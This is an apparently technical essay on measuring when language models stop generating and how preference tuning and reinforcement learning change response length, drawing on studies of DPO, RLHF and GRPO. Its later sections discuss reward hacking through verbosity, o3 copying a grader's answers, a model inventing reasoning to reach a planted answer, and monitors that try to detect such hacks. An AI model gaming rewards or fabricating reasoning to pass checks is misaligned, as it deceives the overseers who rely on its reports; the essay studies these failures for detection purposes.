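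Stratifying by prompt solves the problem in the table, because within each prompt the ratio is 0.50 throughout. But it can't remove differences between responses to the same prompt, which are often large. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) sampled 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On average, the 99th percentile of length for a prompt was nearly 11 times the median. With a constant hazard, it would be less than seven times.

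The paper explains such long tails by treating length as a mixture of termination rates. Early choices commit a response to being brief or detailed, which gives it a rate $p$ that then stays fixed. If $f(p)$ is the distribution of these rates, the probability of running past $n$ tokens is

$$S(n) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n f(p)\,dp.$$

The paper proves that if $f(p)$ behaves like $c\,p^{\alpha-1}$ for rates near zero, then $S(n)$ approaches $c\,\Gamma(\alpha)/n^{\alpha}$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. Long responses are then much more common than under any single constant hazard.

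Under this model, the same argument shows that the hazard approaches $\alpha/n$ late in the text. If tuning multiplies every response's rate by the same number, the constant $c$ changes but $\alpha$ does not, so both checkpoints approach the same late hazard. The pooled hazard ratio therefore drifts to 1 however much tuning changed the rates. For example, if the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and tuning halves them all, the ratio is 0.50 at the first token and 0.995 at the tenth.

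Real responses do not have fixed rates, since the probability of EOS jumps at the ends of sentences. The rate also changes in the paper's example of a response with a very low rate, in which a model writes structured data between an opening and a closing brace. These changes do not alter the direction of the bias, so a ratio that moves towards 1 late in the response is weak evidence that tuning affected only the beginning.

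Dumas and Stensrud recommend comparing survival curves, which avoid the problem because they include all responses from the start. In the example, 34% of reference responses and 48% of tuned responses run past 200 tokens. The difference of 13 percentage points is exactly the average of the differences for short-answer and long-answer prompts. Hazard ratios are still better for locating a change, so it makes sense to report both.

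### Scoring both checkpoints on the same text

Reading both checkpoints' EOS probabilities on the same fixed text, as described earlier, also avoids selection, because neither checkpoint's stopping affects which texts remain.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) used this design to study what reinforcement learning changes. It compared a trained model's next-token probabilities with those of its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the trained model's own answers to competition mathematics problems. The probabilities barely differed at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with a more conservative method. The average difference was largest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose a little near the end. The paper links the late rise to answer formatting and termination, but it did not measure changes in EOS separately from other tokens.

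The same paper also shows why comparing models on fixed text is not enough. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote gradually recovered the trained model's gains in accuracy. A few tokens can therefore determine how a response develops, and a comparison on fixed text misses this effect because it holds those tokens constant.

Suppose a model can begin with a quick guess, after which its hazard is 0.02, or with careful working, after which its hazard is 0.002. Tuning raises the share of guesses from 50% to 80% and changes nothing else. Given the same text, both checkpoints assign EOS the same probability, so the fixed-text ratio is 1 everywhere. On the checkpoints' own responses, the hazard at the start rises from 0.011 to 0.0164, a ratio of about 1.5. A fixed-text comparison would miss a learned shortcut of this form, which could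 easily occur.

The two designs can be combined by having the tuned checkpoint also read the reference checkpoint's responses. Let $h_{A|B}(t)$ be the average stopping probability that checkpoint $A$ gives at position $t$ to the responses by $B$ that are still running. Then

$$h_{T|T} - h_{R|R} = \underbrace{(h_{T|R} - h_{R|R})}_{\text{same text, different model}} + \underbrace{(h_{T|T} - h_{T|R})}_{\text{same model, different text}}.$$

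In the example with short and long answers, the hazard at token 200 falls by only about 0.0002. The change in stopping on the same text lowers it by 0.0012, and the change in which texts are still running raises it by 0.0010. In the guessing example, stopping on the same text does not change, so the whole change in hazard comes from the text.

Repeating the comparison on text generated by the tuned checkpoint is also useful. A text ends where the checkpoint that generated it happened to give EOS a reasonably high probability, so comparing the two checkpoints' EOS probabilities at that point may exaggerate the generating checkpoint's tendency to stop. *Features as Rewards* (2026) measures the difference between a base model and its trained version separately on text generated by each. If both sets of text show the same change in stopping, the change is unlikely to be due to which checkpoint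 generated the text.

Either checkpoint may assign odd probabilities to text it would almost never write, so responses that are improbable under one checkpoint are a poor basis for conclusions about it. An analyst can identify these responses from their token probabilities.

Many models have more than one token that means "stop", so comparing stop probabilities between two checkpoints also requires care about which token is measured. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that the base version of Qwen3 normally ends with a token that marks the end of a text, while the fine-tuned version prefers one that marks the end of a chat message. Near the ends of responses, the base model gave the chat token a probability of about $10^{-11}$. An analyst who tracked only one of the two tokens would mistake the switch between them for an enormous change in the hazard.

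The correct quantity is the total probability of all tokens that end the response:

$$q(\text{text}) = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{end tokens}} P(e \mid \text{text}).$$

A model's settings list its end tokens but don't show which one it tends to use. The base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 list the same two, but each tends to use a different one. In K2-Horizon, a model with public checkpoints from several stages of training, the main end token changed mostly during the middle stage, while the list stayed the same. For agents, Yang and colleagues warn against automatically adding up the probabilities of all the listed tokens, because some may hand control to a tool instead of ending the response.

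### Stopping as part of the KL divergence

Many developers already log the KL divergence between the model in training and a reference checkpoint. At each position of a text, it divides into a part for stopping and a part for content. Let the tuned checkpoint stop with probability $p$ and the reference with probability $q$, and let $P_c$ and $Q_c$ be their probabilities for the next token if the response continues. Since a token $v$ other than EOS has probability $(1-p)P_c(v)$ under the tuned checkpoint and $(1-q)Q_c(v)$ under the reference,

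$$D_{\text{KL}} = \underbrace{p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{stop or continue}} + \underbrace{(1-p)\,D_{\text{KL}}(P_c \,\|\, Q_c)}_{\text{content}}.$$

This is a case of a general rule in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) for outputs grouped by the action they represent. The total divergence is the divergence between groups plus the average divergence within groups. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the divergence for a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each position, where the expectation is over text that the trained model writes. Adding up the stopping parts across positions therefore gives the part of the total divergence that comes from decisions to stop.

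That share can be small even when stopping has changed a lot. If tuning triples a constant hazard from 0.001 to 0.003, the mean length falls from 1,000 tokens to 333. The stopping part of the divergence is only about 0.0013 nats per position (a nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms), or 0.43 nats over an average response. Changing the odds between two words from 60:40 to 70:30 adds 0.022 nats at a single position, so twenty such changes add about as much divergence as cutting the average response to a third of its length.

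A KL penalty during training therefore does little to prevent a model from learning to stop early, and the total KL divergence is a poor way to detect it. Logging the stopping part of the divergence separately would make the change visible. The hazard ratio is still needed to show whether the tuned checkpoint stops sooner or later, because the divergence is positive in both cases.

The divergence becomes infinite if the sampling rule excludes EOS for the reference checkpoint but not for the tuned one. *Sparse but Critical* avoids this by using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each checkpoint with the average of the two and never exceeds $\log 2$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can be divided into stopping and content terms in the same way.

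### Sample size and effect size

The precision of a hazard ratio depends on the number of endings, so responses that the cap cuts off add little. If two checkpoints have $d$ endings between them, split about equally, and the ratio is close to 1, the variance of its logarithm is about $4/d$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio $r$ at the 5% significance level, the true log ratio must be $1.96 + 0.84$ standard errors from zero. The required number of endings is therefore

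$$d = \frac{4\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln r)^2}.$$

The table applies this formula to a reference checkpoint with a constant hazard of 0.005. Its responses average 200 tokens, and 36.7% of them are longer than 200 tokens.

| Hazard ratio | Endings needed | Tuned mean length | Tuned responses past 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 630 | 250 | 44.9% |
| 0.90 | 2,830 | 222 | 40.6% |
| 0.98 | 77,000 | 204 | 37.4% |
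| 0.99 | 311,000 | 202 | 37.1% |

Observing 77,000 deaths in a medical trial would be infeasible, but generating 77,000 responses of 200 tokens takes little compute. Almost any further training will change the hazard slightly, so with enough samples nearly every pair of checkpoints will differ significantly. *Standardised survival probabilities* warns that a hazard ratio can be significant even when the difference in survival is too small to matter to patients. Similarly, a significant ratio of 0.98 adds only four tokens to the average response. An analyst should decide in advance how large a change would justify an audit, ideally based on the changes that harmless training produces.

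These counts are for one overall ratio. Estimating a separate ratio in each of 20 bands with the same precision requires that many endings in every band. If nothing has changed between checkpoints, testing all 20 ratios at the 5% level will still produce about one false positive on average.

Sampling more responses also can't make up for having few prompts, because tuning may affect some prompts more than others. Suppose the log hazard ratio varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 50 prompts, the average log ratio has a standard error of at least 0.07, however many responses the analyst samples for each. A true average ratio of 0.90 is then at most 1.5 standard errors from no change. Detecting it with 80% probability takes about 180 prompts, even with unlimited responses to each.

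## Length faults of preference-tuned models

Models usually write longer responses after preference tuning, and this is the best-documented change in when they stop. Most researchers measured it by mean length. A few also looked at the probability of EOS on fixed text, but they did not estimate a termination hazard from a model's own responses. The expected hazard therefore has to be derived from the mathematics of the training methods and checked against the reported lengths.

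### How a preference pair changes stopping

A response of length $T$ consists of $T-1$ decisions not to stop, one decision to stop, and a choice of words. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the model gives to EOS at position $t$, and let $c_t$ be the probability of the token it writes there, given that it does not stop. The probability of the whole response $y$ is then

$$\pi(y) = \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}(1-q_t)}_{\text{not stopping earlier}} \times \underbrace{q_T}_{\text{stopping at } T} \times \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} c_t}_{\text{content}}.$$

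Adding this up over all texts of length $T$ gives the familiar $S(T-1)\,h(T)$.

DPO compares this probability under the model in training, $\pi$, with its value under the reference checkpoint, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right].$$

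Training reduces the loss by increasing the margin $m$. The constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the coefficient in the Cox model) sets how close the model must stay to the reference, and a smaller $\beta$ constrains it less. Since the logarithm turns products into sums, $m$ splits into a stopping part and a content part.

The effect on stopping is easiest to see when the preferred response repeats the rejected one and then adds a paragraph. All the factors before the rejected response's EOS are the same for both texts, so they cancel. At the next position, one response stops and the other continues. If $q$ is the probability of EOS there, the two stopping decisions at that position contribute

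$$-\beta\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{q_{\text{ref}}}{1-q_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

to the margin, which grows without limit as $q$ falls. Suppose the reference gives EOS a probability of one half at this point and $\beta$ is 0.1. If this position alone had to raise the modeled chance of preferring $y_w$ from 50% to 90%, $q$ would have to fall to about $3 \times 10^{-10}$. In real training, the content contributes to the margin too, so $q$ need not fall that far. But the same margin always requires a larger change in log probability when $\beta$ is smaller.

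Most pairs don't overlap so neatly. For these, suppose that training shifts the log-odds of EOS by the same small amount $\delta$ at every position. This changes $\log q_t$ by $(1-q_t)\delta$ and $\log(1-q_t)$ by $-q_t\delta$. Adding up the changes along a response gives $\delta(1-Q)$, where $Q$ is the sum of the EOS probabilities at all its positions, including the last. The margin therefore changes by

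$$\beta\,\delta\,\bigl[Q(y_l) - Q(y_w)\bigr].$$

A longer response has usually passed more places where it could have ended, so its $Q$ is usually larger. If EOS has a probability of 0.01 everywhere, a preferred response of 150 tokens has a $Q$ of 1.5 and a rejected one of 100 tokens has a $Q$ of 1. The margin grows when $\delta$ is negative, so training on this pair lowers the hazard everywhere. Training would raise the hazard if the rejected response were the longer one.

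A dataset with no length gap might still lower the hazard. Suppose the reference gives EOS a probability of 0.9 at the end of both responses. Raising it to 1 at the preferred ending adds about $0.1\beta$ to the margin, while cutting it to 0.009 at the rejected ending adds $4.6\beta$, so most of the available gain comes from making the rejected ending less likely. If the model can't tell a good ending from a bad one in new text, it may become less likely to stop at either.

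### Reward models that favor length

In RLHF, the pressure on stopping comes from the reward model. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, a standard result on which DPO also rests. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the reward model adds $a$ points for every token and its score is otherwise unrelated to length. The ideal policy's hazard is then

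$$h^*(t) = \frac{h_{\text{ref}}(t)}{E_{\text{ref}}\bigl[e^{a(T-t)/\beta} \mid T \ge t\bigr]}.$$

The denominator is an average over the reference responses that reach position $t$, and it exceeds 1 whenever some of them continue past $t$. A reward for length therefore lowers the hazard at every position except the last one that any response could reach. The proportional drop is largest where the most text remains.

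With a constant reference hazard $h$, the new hazard is approximately $h - a/\beta$. If $h = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0.04$, a bonus of $a = 0.0001$ points per token (0.01 points per 100 tokens) halves the hazard and doubles the mean length from 200 tokens to about 400. If $a/\beta$ is larger than $h$, the formula gives no finite mean length, and responses grow until they reach the cap or the reward levels off.

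In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped the responses by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward had risen within each bin. They also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to responses of a set target length.

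| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the original model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the original model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from moving responses into longer length groups. Other changes accounted for a larger share of the gain on Stack, which may be partly because the original model's responses were already close to the length limit.

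The WebGPT figures imply a bonus of about 0.006 points per token, and $\beta$ was 0.04, so $a/\beta$ was around 0.15. This is much higher than the hazard of a model that averages 100 tokens, which is about 0.01. If the reward had kept rising at that rate indefinitely, the ideal policy would never have ended a response. Either the reward leveled off for longer responses, or training ended well before reaching the ideal policy.

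The win rates come from AI judges, which may themselves favor longer responses. But training with the length-only reward improved more than length. PPO with this reward gave 118 tokens and a win rate of 56%, while picking the longest of eight responses from the original WebGPT model gave 141 tokens and 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to learn to write more descriptively.

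Training a reward model on WebGPT data in which neither response tended to be longer reduced the correlation between its score and length from 0.72 to −0.13. However, its accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. The original reward model seems to have learned mostly to prefer longer responses. Mean response length more than doubled on WebGPT, which was enough to reveal the fault. Nobody measured the termination hazard, so the prediction that it falls everywhere remains untested.

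Newer reward models still have length biases, though not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it is given.

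All five had a statistically significant length bias. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, performed no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think the developers of these models went too far in selecting training data to remove the preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting length alone can also shift the bias to something else.

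Other kinds of judges still favor length. According to Wang and colleagues, models that score each step of a solution are strongly biased towards long steps. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, acting as the reward model, systematically preferred long answers even when those answers were wrong.

A bias against length makes $a$ negative in the formula above, which raises the hazard. If a reward model penalizes length on math problems and rewards it in conversation, the two effects could cancel in a mean over both. Computing a separate mean for each type of prompt would reveal both effects.

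### Verbosity after DPO

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. Preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the set of conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the set of summaries. After DPO, the models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ made them longer still.

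A gap of four tokens seems too small to explain a doubling. With a constant hazard of 1/77, this gap makes the average $Q$ of the preferred responses only about 0.05 higher than that of the rejected ones. The unequal gains at good and bad endings may explain some of the rest. The training data also contain few responses of 200 tokens or more, so the loss hardly constrains the EOS probability at those positions. A model that has missed its usual ending may then continue for a long time, which would produce a heavier tail, with the hazard falling most beyond the lengths in the data.

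Park and colleagues also blame behavior outside the training data, but by a different argument. DPO implicitly defines a reward, $\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the tuned models' own responses.

Part of that correlation is probably arithmetic. In text sampled from the tuned model, each token adds a positive amount to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on average, because the expected value of its contribution is the KL divergence at that position. Longer responses contain more of these terms, so they would tend to score higher even if tuning had taught the model nothing about length.

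In one DPO run on the conversations, responses almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same time, while response length and KL divergence continued to rise. Anyone tracking mean length would have noticed the fault at the first few checkpoints. A hazard could be estimated from the length histograms that Park and colleagues published, but each covers only 256 responses, so there are few in the tail.

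Their remedy adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin, where $|y|$ is the length of a response. When the preferred response is longer, this term supplies part of the margin, so training changes the model less. In the earlier formula, this subtracts $\alpha$ from the per-token bonus $a$. At the end of the same run, the model trained with this term had a higher win rate than the standard DPO model, with responses almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

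Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute the problem to the DPO loss. They differentiate it with respect to the probabilities $\pi(y_w)$ and $\pi(y_l)$ and find that the derivatives are inversely proportional to those probabilities. They conclude that a long preferred response dominates the update, because long responses have much lower probabilities.

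This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model's weights affect the loss through the log probabilities, and the derivatives with respect to those are $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$, which are equal in size whatever the lengths. But a longer response does contribute more terms to the update, which is what $Q$ measures.

One variant of DPO gives less weight to the part of the longer response that extends past the length of the shorter one. This weakens the incentive to keep generating beyond that point. With three families of models, it produced responses 10% to 40% shorter than those of standard DPO, with better scores.

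### Measurements of the end-of-sequence token

Two studies looked directly at EOS after DPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, applied DPO to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with several values of $\beta$. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the average change in its log probability on held-out responses. Most tokens became less likely. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, EOS had the largest drop, and the drop was larger when $\beta$ was smaller.

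They call the changes to some tokens extreme, noting that a log difference of −10 means a factor of about 22,000. They conclude that a KL constraint on whole responses doesn't prevent extreme changes to single tokens. This fits the earlier calculation that a large change in stopping can add very little to the total divergence.

The study also compared DPO with two other training objectives:

| Objective | Mean length | Benchmark score |
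|---|---|---|
| None (before preference tuning) | 205 | 7.57 |
| DPO | 359 | 16.25 |
| Reference replaced by the response's probability without its prompt | 389 | 13.63 |
| No reference | 745 | 12.84 |

The AlpacaEval 2 benchmark has GPT-4 compare a model's responses with GPT-4's own, then adjusts for length. Without a reference model, the EOS probabilities became more extreme but differed less between the endings of good and bad responses. This matches the mechanism above, where a model that can't tell these endings apart becomes less likely to stop at either.

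These measurements cover only the places where responses in the dataset ended, so they are not hazards. If the hazard were constant, a 43% fall would lengthen the average response from 205 tokens to 359. The fall in EOS probability at the dataset's endings, by a factor of hundreds or thousands, can't be typical of the positions where the tuned model stops. Presumably the model continues past many of those endings and stops at others where it gives EOS a higher probability. The fixed-text measurement helps to explain why responses got longer, but the increase was already visible in mean length.

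*TD-DPO* followed the EOS probability further. It aimed to stop models that play a therapist from agreeing when an autistic child says something wrong. The training data were 912 pairs of short Chinese replies. GPT-4.1 made one reply in each pair by changing the other as little as possible. The preferred replies averaged 16.3 characters and the rejected ones 12.8.

On the test dialogues, the EOS probability at the end of the reference reply was much lower after DPO than after supervised tuning alone, and the gap remained over 16 further steps of greedy decoding. The models' own replies had changed accordingly:

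| | Supervised tuning | DPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 9.54 | 17.76 | 7.75 |
| Replies of 30 tokens or more | 2.20% | 10.44% | 0.55% |
| Repetition of four-token sequences | 0.98% | 4.13% | 0.33% |

In one dialogue, the child says that excavators have wings. The DPO model corrects the mistake but then repeats the question "What type of machine is it?" many times. It seems to have missed the natural ending and fallen into a loop.

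A fault of this kind should shrink the hazard's peak where replies normally end, then keep the hazard low among the looping replies. The published figures fit this pattern but don't establish it. Nine-tenths of the DPO replies had fewer than 30 tokens. If those replies averaged 9 tokens, the rest would have to average about 93. If they averaged 15, the rest would have to average only about 41, and the fault would look more like a lower hazard everywhere. Mean length nearly doubled, which would have been enough to detect a problem, but only the share of long replies and the repetition rate suggest looping.

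The *TD-DPO* curve of cases still below an EOS threshold $\tau$ is

$$S_\tau(t) = \Pr\Bigl(\max_{0 \le j \le t} p_j \le \tau\Bigr),$$

where $p_j$ is the EOS probability $j$ steps after the reference ending. The curve resembles a survival function because it can only fall, but it doesn't measure how many replies are still running. Suppose the EOS probability is 0.25 at every step from 0 to 16. It never exceeds a threshold of 0.3, so the case counts as unfinished throughout, yet under full sampling only 0.8% of replies would still be running. If the probability is instead 0.35 at the first step and zero afterwards, the case counts as finished immediately, although 65% of sampled replies would never end.

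The threshold of 0.5 is easier to interpret because a token with a probability above one half is always the most likely, so greedy decoding would pick it. The curve for $\tau = 0.5$ is therefore an upper limit on the share of greedy replies that would still be running after the reference ending. DPO's curve was well above that of supervised tuning at both 0.3 and 0.5. After the first step, though, each model was conditioned on its own continuation, so the curves reflect differences in text as well as in stopping.

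The method the paper is named after changes how much each token counts in the DPO loss. It finds where the two replies differ and doubles the weight of those parts in the rejected reply, while halving the weight of the tokens that both replies share. The paper also tried other weightings, which happen to test the EOS explanation. Every token outside the edited parts counts as shared, presumably including EOS, since both replies end with it.

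| Method | Weight of shared tokens, preferred reply | Weight of shared tokens, rejected reply | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 17.76 |
| Reweight the preferred reply only | 0.5 | 1 | 17.16 |
| Reweight both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.00 |
| TD-DPO | 1 | 0.5 | 7.75 |
| Ignore shared tokens | 0 | 0 | 9.32 |

Replies are longest in the two rows where the loss penalizes, at full strength, ending where the rejected reply ended. When the loss ignores the shared tokens, the mean length stays close to the 9.54 tokens of supervised tuning. The paper attributes the damage to drift in shared tokens generally, not to EOS specifically. The weight of the edited tokens also varies between methods, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

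The length gap in the data mattered much less. When GPT-4.1 could rewrite freely, the gap between preferred and rejected replies grew from 3.5 characters to 7.6, but the DPO model's replies grew only from 17.8 tokens to 19.2. SimPO, a method that divides a response's log probability by its length and uses no reference model, produced replies of 7.9 tokens from the original pairs. Training without a reference model therefore doesn't always lead to long responses.

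### Length inflation under GRPO

Developers can also run GRPO with a reward model instead of a verifier. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, did this with two Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off. They compared ordinary GRPO with a version called GR³, which divides the reward by a number that grows with length:

$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

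where $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the group. They tested the models on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares responses without any adjustment for length, and on the length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, initial | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
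| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, initial | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's responses on Arena-Hard. If the hazard were constant, this would mean that the chance of stopping at each position had halved. GR³ achieved a higher score at almost exactly the original length, so the extra tokens were unnecessary.

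The result is puzzling at first because the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues tested and whose developers had tried to remove its preference for length. The bias may differ between math problems and conversation, and it may also have been too small to notice. The KL penalty in these runs had a strength of only 0.001, so by the earlier formula, a bonus of less than a millionth of a point per token would halve a hazard of 1/1,171.

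The size of the correction supports the second explanation. For conversation, Li, Lou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.00133, so a response twice the average length loses only about 0.13 percentage points more of its reward than an average one. Dividing the resulting slope by the strength of the KL penalty gives a change in the hazard of about 0.001, roughly the size of the initial hazard. The calculation is rough, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which would increase the effect of both the bonus and the penalty.

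Mean length was enough to detect the fault in ordinary GRPO. GR³ is the more interesting case for hazard models. Qwen3-8B's mean response length on Arena-Hard changed by only seven tokens after GR³ training, while its score rose by more than 15 points. During training, its responses first grew and then shrank. The final model may have ended its responses at quite different lengths from the initial one, but the published averages are not enough to tell.

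Some reward models do not inflate response length under GRPO. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) scores a response by having a model infer the instruction from the response and comparing the result with the real instruction. Off-topic padding makes the inferred instruction less accurate. GRPO with this reward improved results on every benchmark without a corresponding increase in length.

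GRPO can also change length without any bias in the reward. Many versions average the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. A response with advantage $\hat A_i$ and length $|y_i|$ then gives each of its tokens a weight of

$$\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}.$$

GRPO can divide each answer's loss by its length. If two wrong answers have the same negative advantage but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the longer one, including its EOS, then receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore discourages short wrong answers more than long ones, and it encourages short correct answers more than long ones. The GRPO formula that Li, Lou and colleagues print doesn't divide by length, so if their code follows it, this bias can't explain the doubling they found.

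Here the cause-specific hazard of a wrong ending should fall early in the response, while that of a correct ending should rise. The two changes could largely cancel in the total hazard and in the mean length.

Some weak evidence supports this. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model trained with GRPO to an early checkpoint on 100 grade-school math problems. Wrong answers grew from 281 tokens to 295 on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. But only some of the 100 answers were wrong, and the two checkpoints may have failed on different problems, so a difference of 14 tokens could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, separate means for correct and wrong answers were enough to find it.

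### When verbosity counts as reward hacking

Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for length may be legitimate, since a longer answer can contain more information. Wang and colleagues count verbosity as reward hacking when it raises the reward model's score without making the response more helpful, accurate or faithful. Applying that definition requires a quality measure that length doesn't inflate.

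Whether a model appears to improve can depend on whether the score adjusts for length. Under GRPO, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on AlpacaEval, which adjusts for length. If the adjusted score represents the true reward, the model got worse, which is reward hacking even by the strict definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, but if the unadjusted score does, the model improved and only became long-winded. The adjusted score isn't neutral either, because the adjustment also removes credit for detail that readers wanted.

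Qwen3-8B improved on both benchmarks, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of reward hacking. But GR³ improved more with half the tokens, which suggests that the extra length raised the proxy reward and did little else. Under the wider usage, that part of the change is a hack. A second training run with a mild length penalty takes a lot of compute, but it directly tests whether the quality survives when the responses are shorter.

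Fein and colleagues' method takes less compute and tests the reward model before any training. They require only that length not affect the reward when correctness is the same. If a reward model fails this test, the policy can exploit the flaw. A longer response from the tuned model is then more suspicious, though it could still be better.

The therapist model that loops is harder to classify. DPO raised the share of its replies that avoided agreeing with the child's mistakes from 58% to 87%, as judged by GPT-4.1, so the model learned what its developers wanted. It also learned to fail to stop when its replies should end, but repeating the question earned no reward because DPO never scores the replies a model writes during training. The looping therefore seems more like a side effect of the loss than a shortcut, even though the EOS probability fell just as it might in a model that had learned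 to pad its answers.

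## Whether learning a shortcut changes when a model stops

The therapist model became less likely to stop even though it had not learned a shortcut. Using the hazard as a detector also requires the reverse, that a model which does learn a shortcut changes when it stops. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A shortcut takes less work than the task, or different work.
2. That difference changes where the response ends.
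3. The change shows in the termination hazard even if the mean length stays the same.

The clearest support for the idea that shortcuts save work comes from agents. In Thaman's log task, for example, o3 skipped most of the steps by copying the grader's answers. A shortcut may not make a written solution shorter, because a model that already has the answer can still write a full page of reasoning.

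### Planted loopholes in math and code

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, looked for hacks hidden behind reasoning that appears normal. They planted four loopholes:

| | Loophole in the prompt | Loophole in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math | The correct answer stands before the question, disguised as a problem number | The verifier accepts any negative number |
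| Code | The prompt contains the solution and tells the model not to use it | The checker accepts any program that contains the keyword "else" |

They trained small models on each version with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt. They also trained models on clean versions of the tasks. A run counted as hacking once it earned more reward than the clean run. To label individual responses, they either replaced the hint with a wrong one or rescored the response with a repaired verifier. A response that passed only because of the loophole counted as a hack.

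One puzzle is to work out how many carrots a horse can earn by jumping around a chessboard. The model's own working gave 2, but the number hidden in the prompt was 0. The model then generated an argument that the horse would always pay more in rent than it earned, and answered 0.

Their detector, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at several percentages of its length and makes the model answer at once. In math, it samples five answers at each cut and averages their proxy reward. If $r(u)$ is the average reward after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

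$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 r(u)\,du.$$

A high score means the model could have collected the reward early. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the model's average score before training.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with a text monitor, a larger language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is honest. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that get flagged. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with hints in every prompt, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in math, and the monitor about 0.7. In code, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. When only part of the math training data had a loophole, TRACE still rose above 0.8 and beat the monitor. Its code score is modest, since flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67 if half of the responses were hacks.

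In the math experiments with hidden answers, the TRACE paper also tracked mean reasoning length and KL divergence during training. Both changed similarly in the hacking run and the clean run, so monitoring mean length would not have revealed the hack. The TRACE score rose sharply only in the hacking run.

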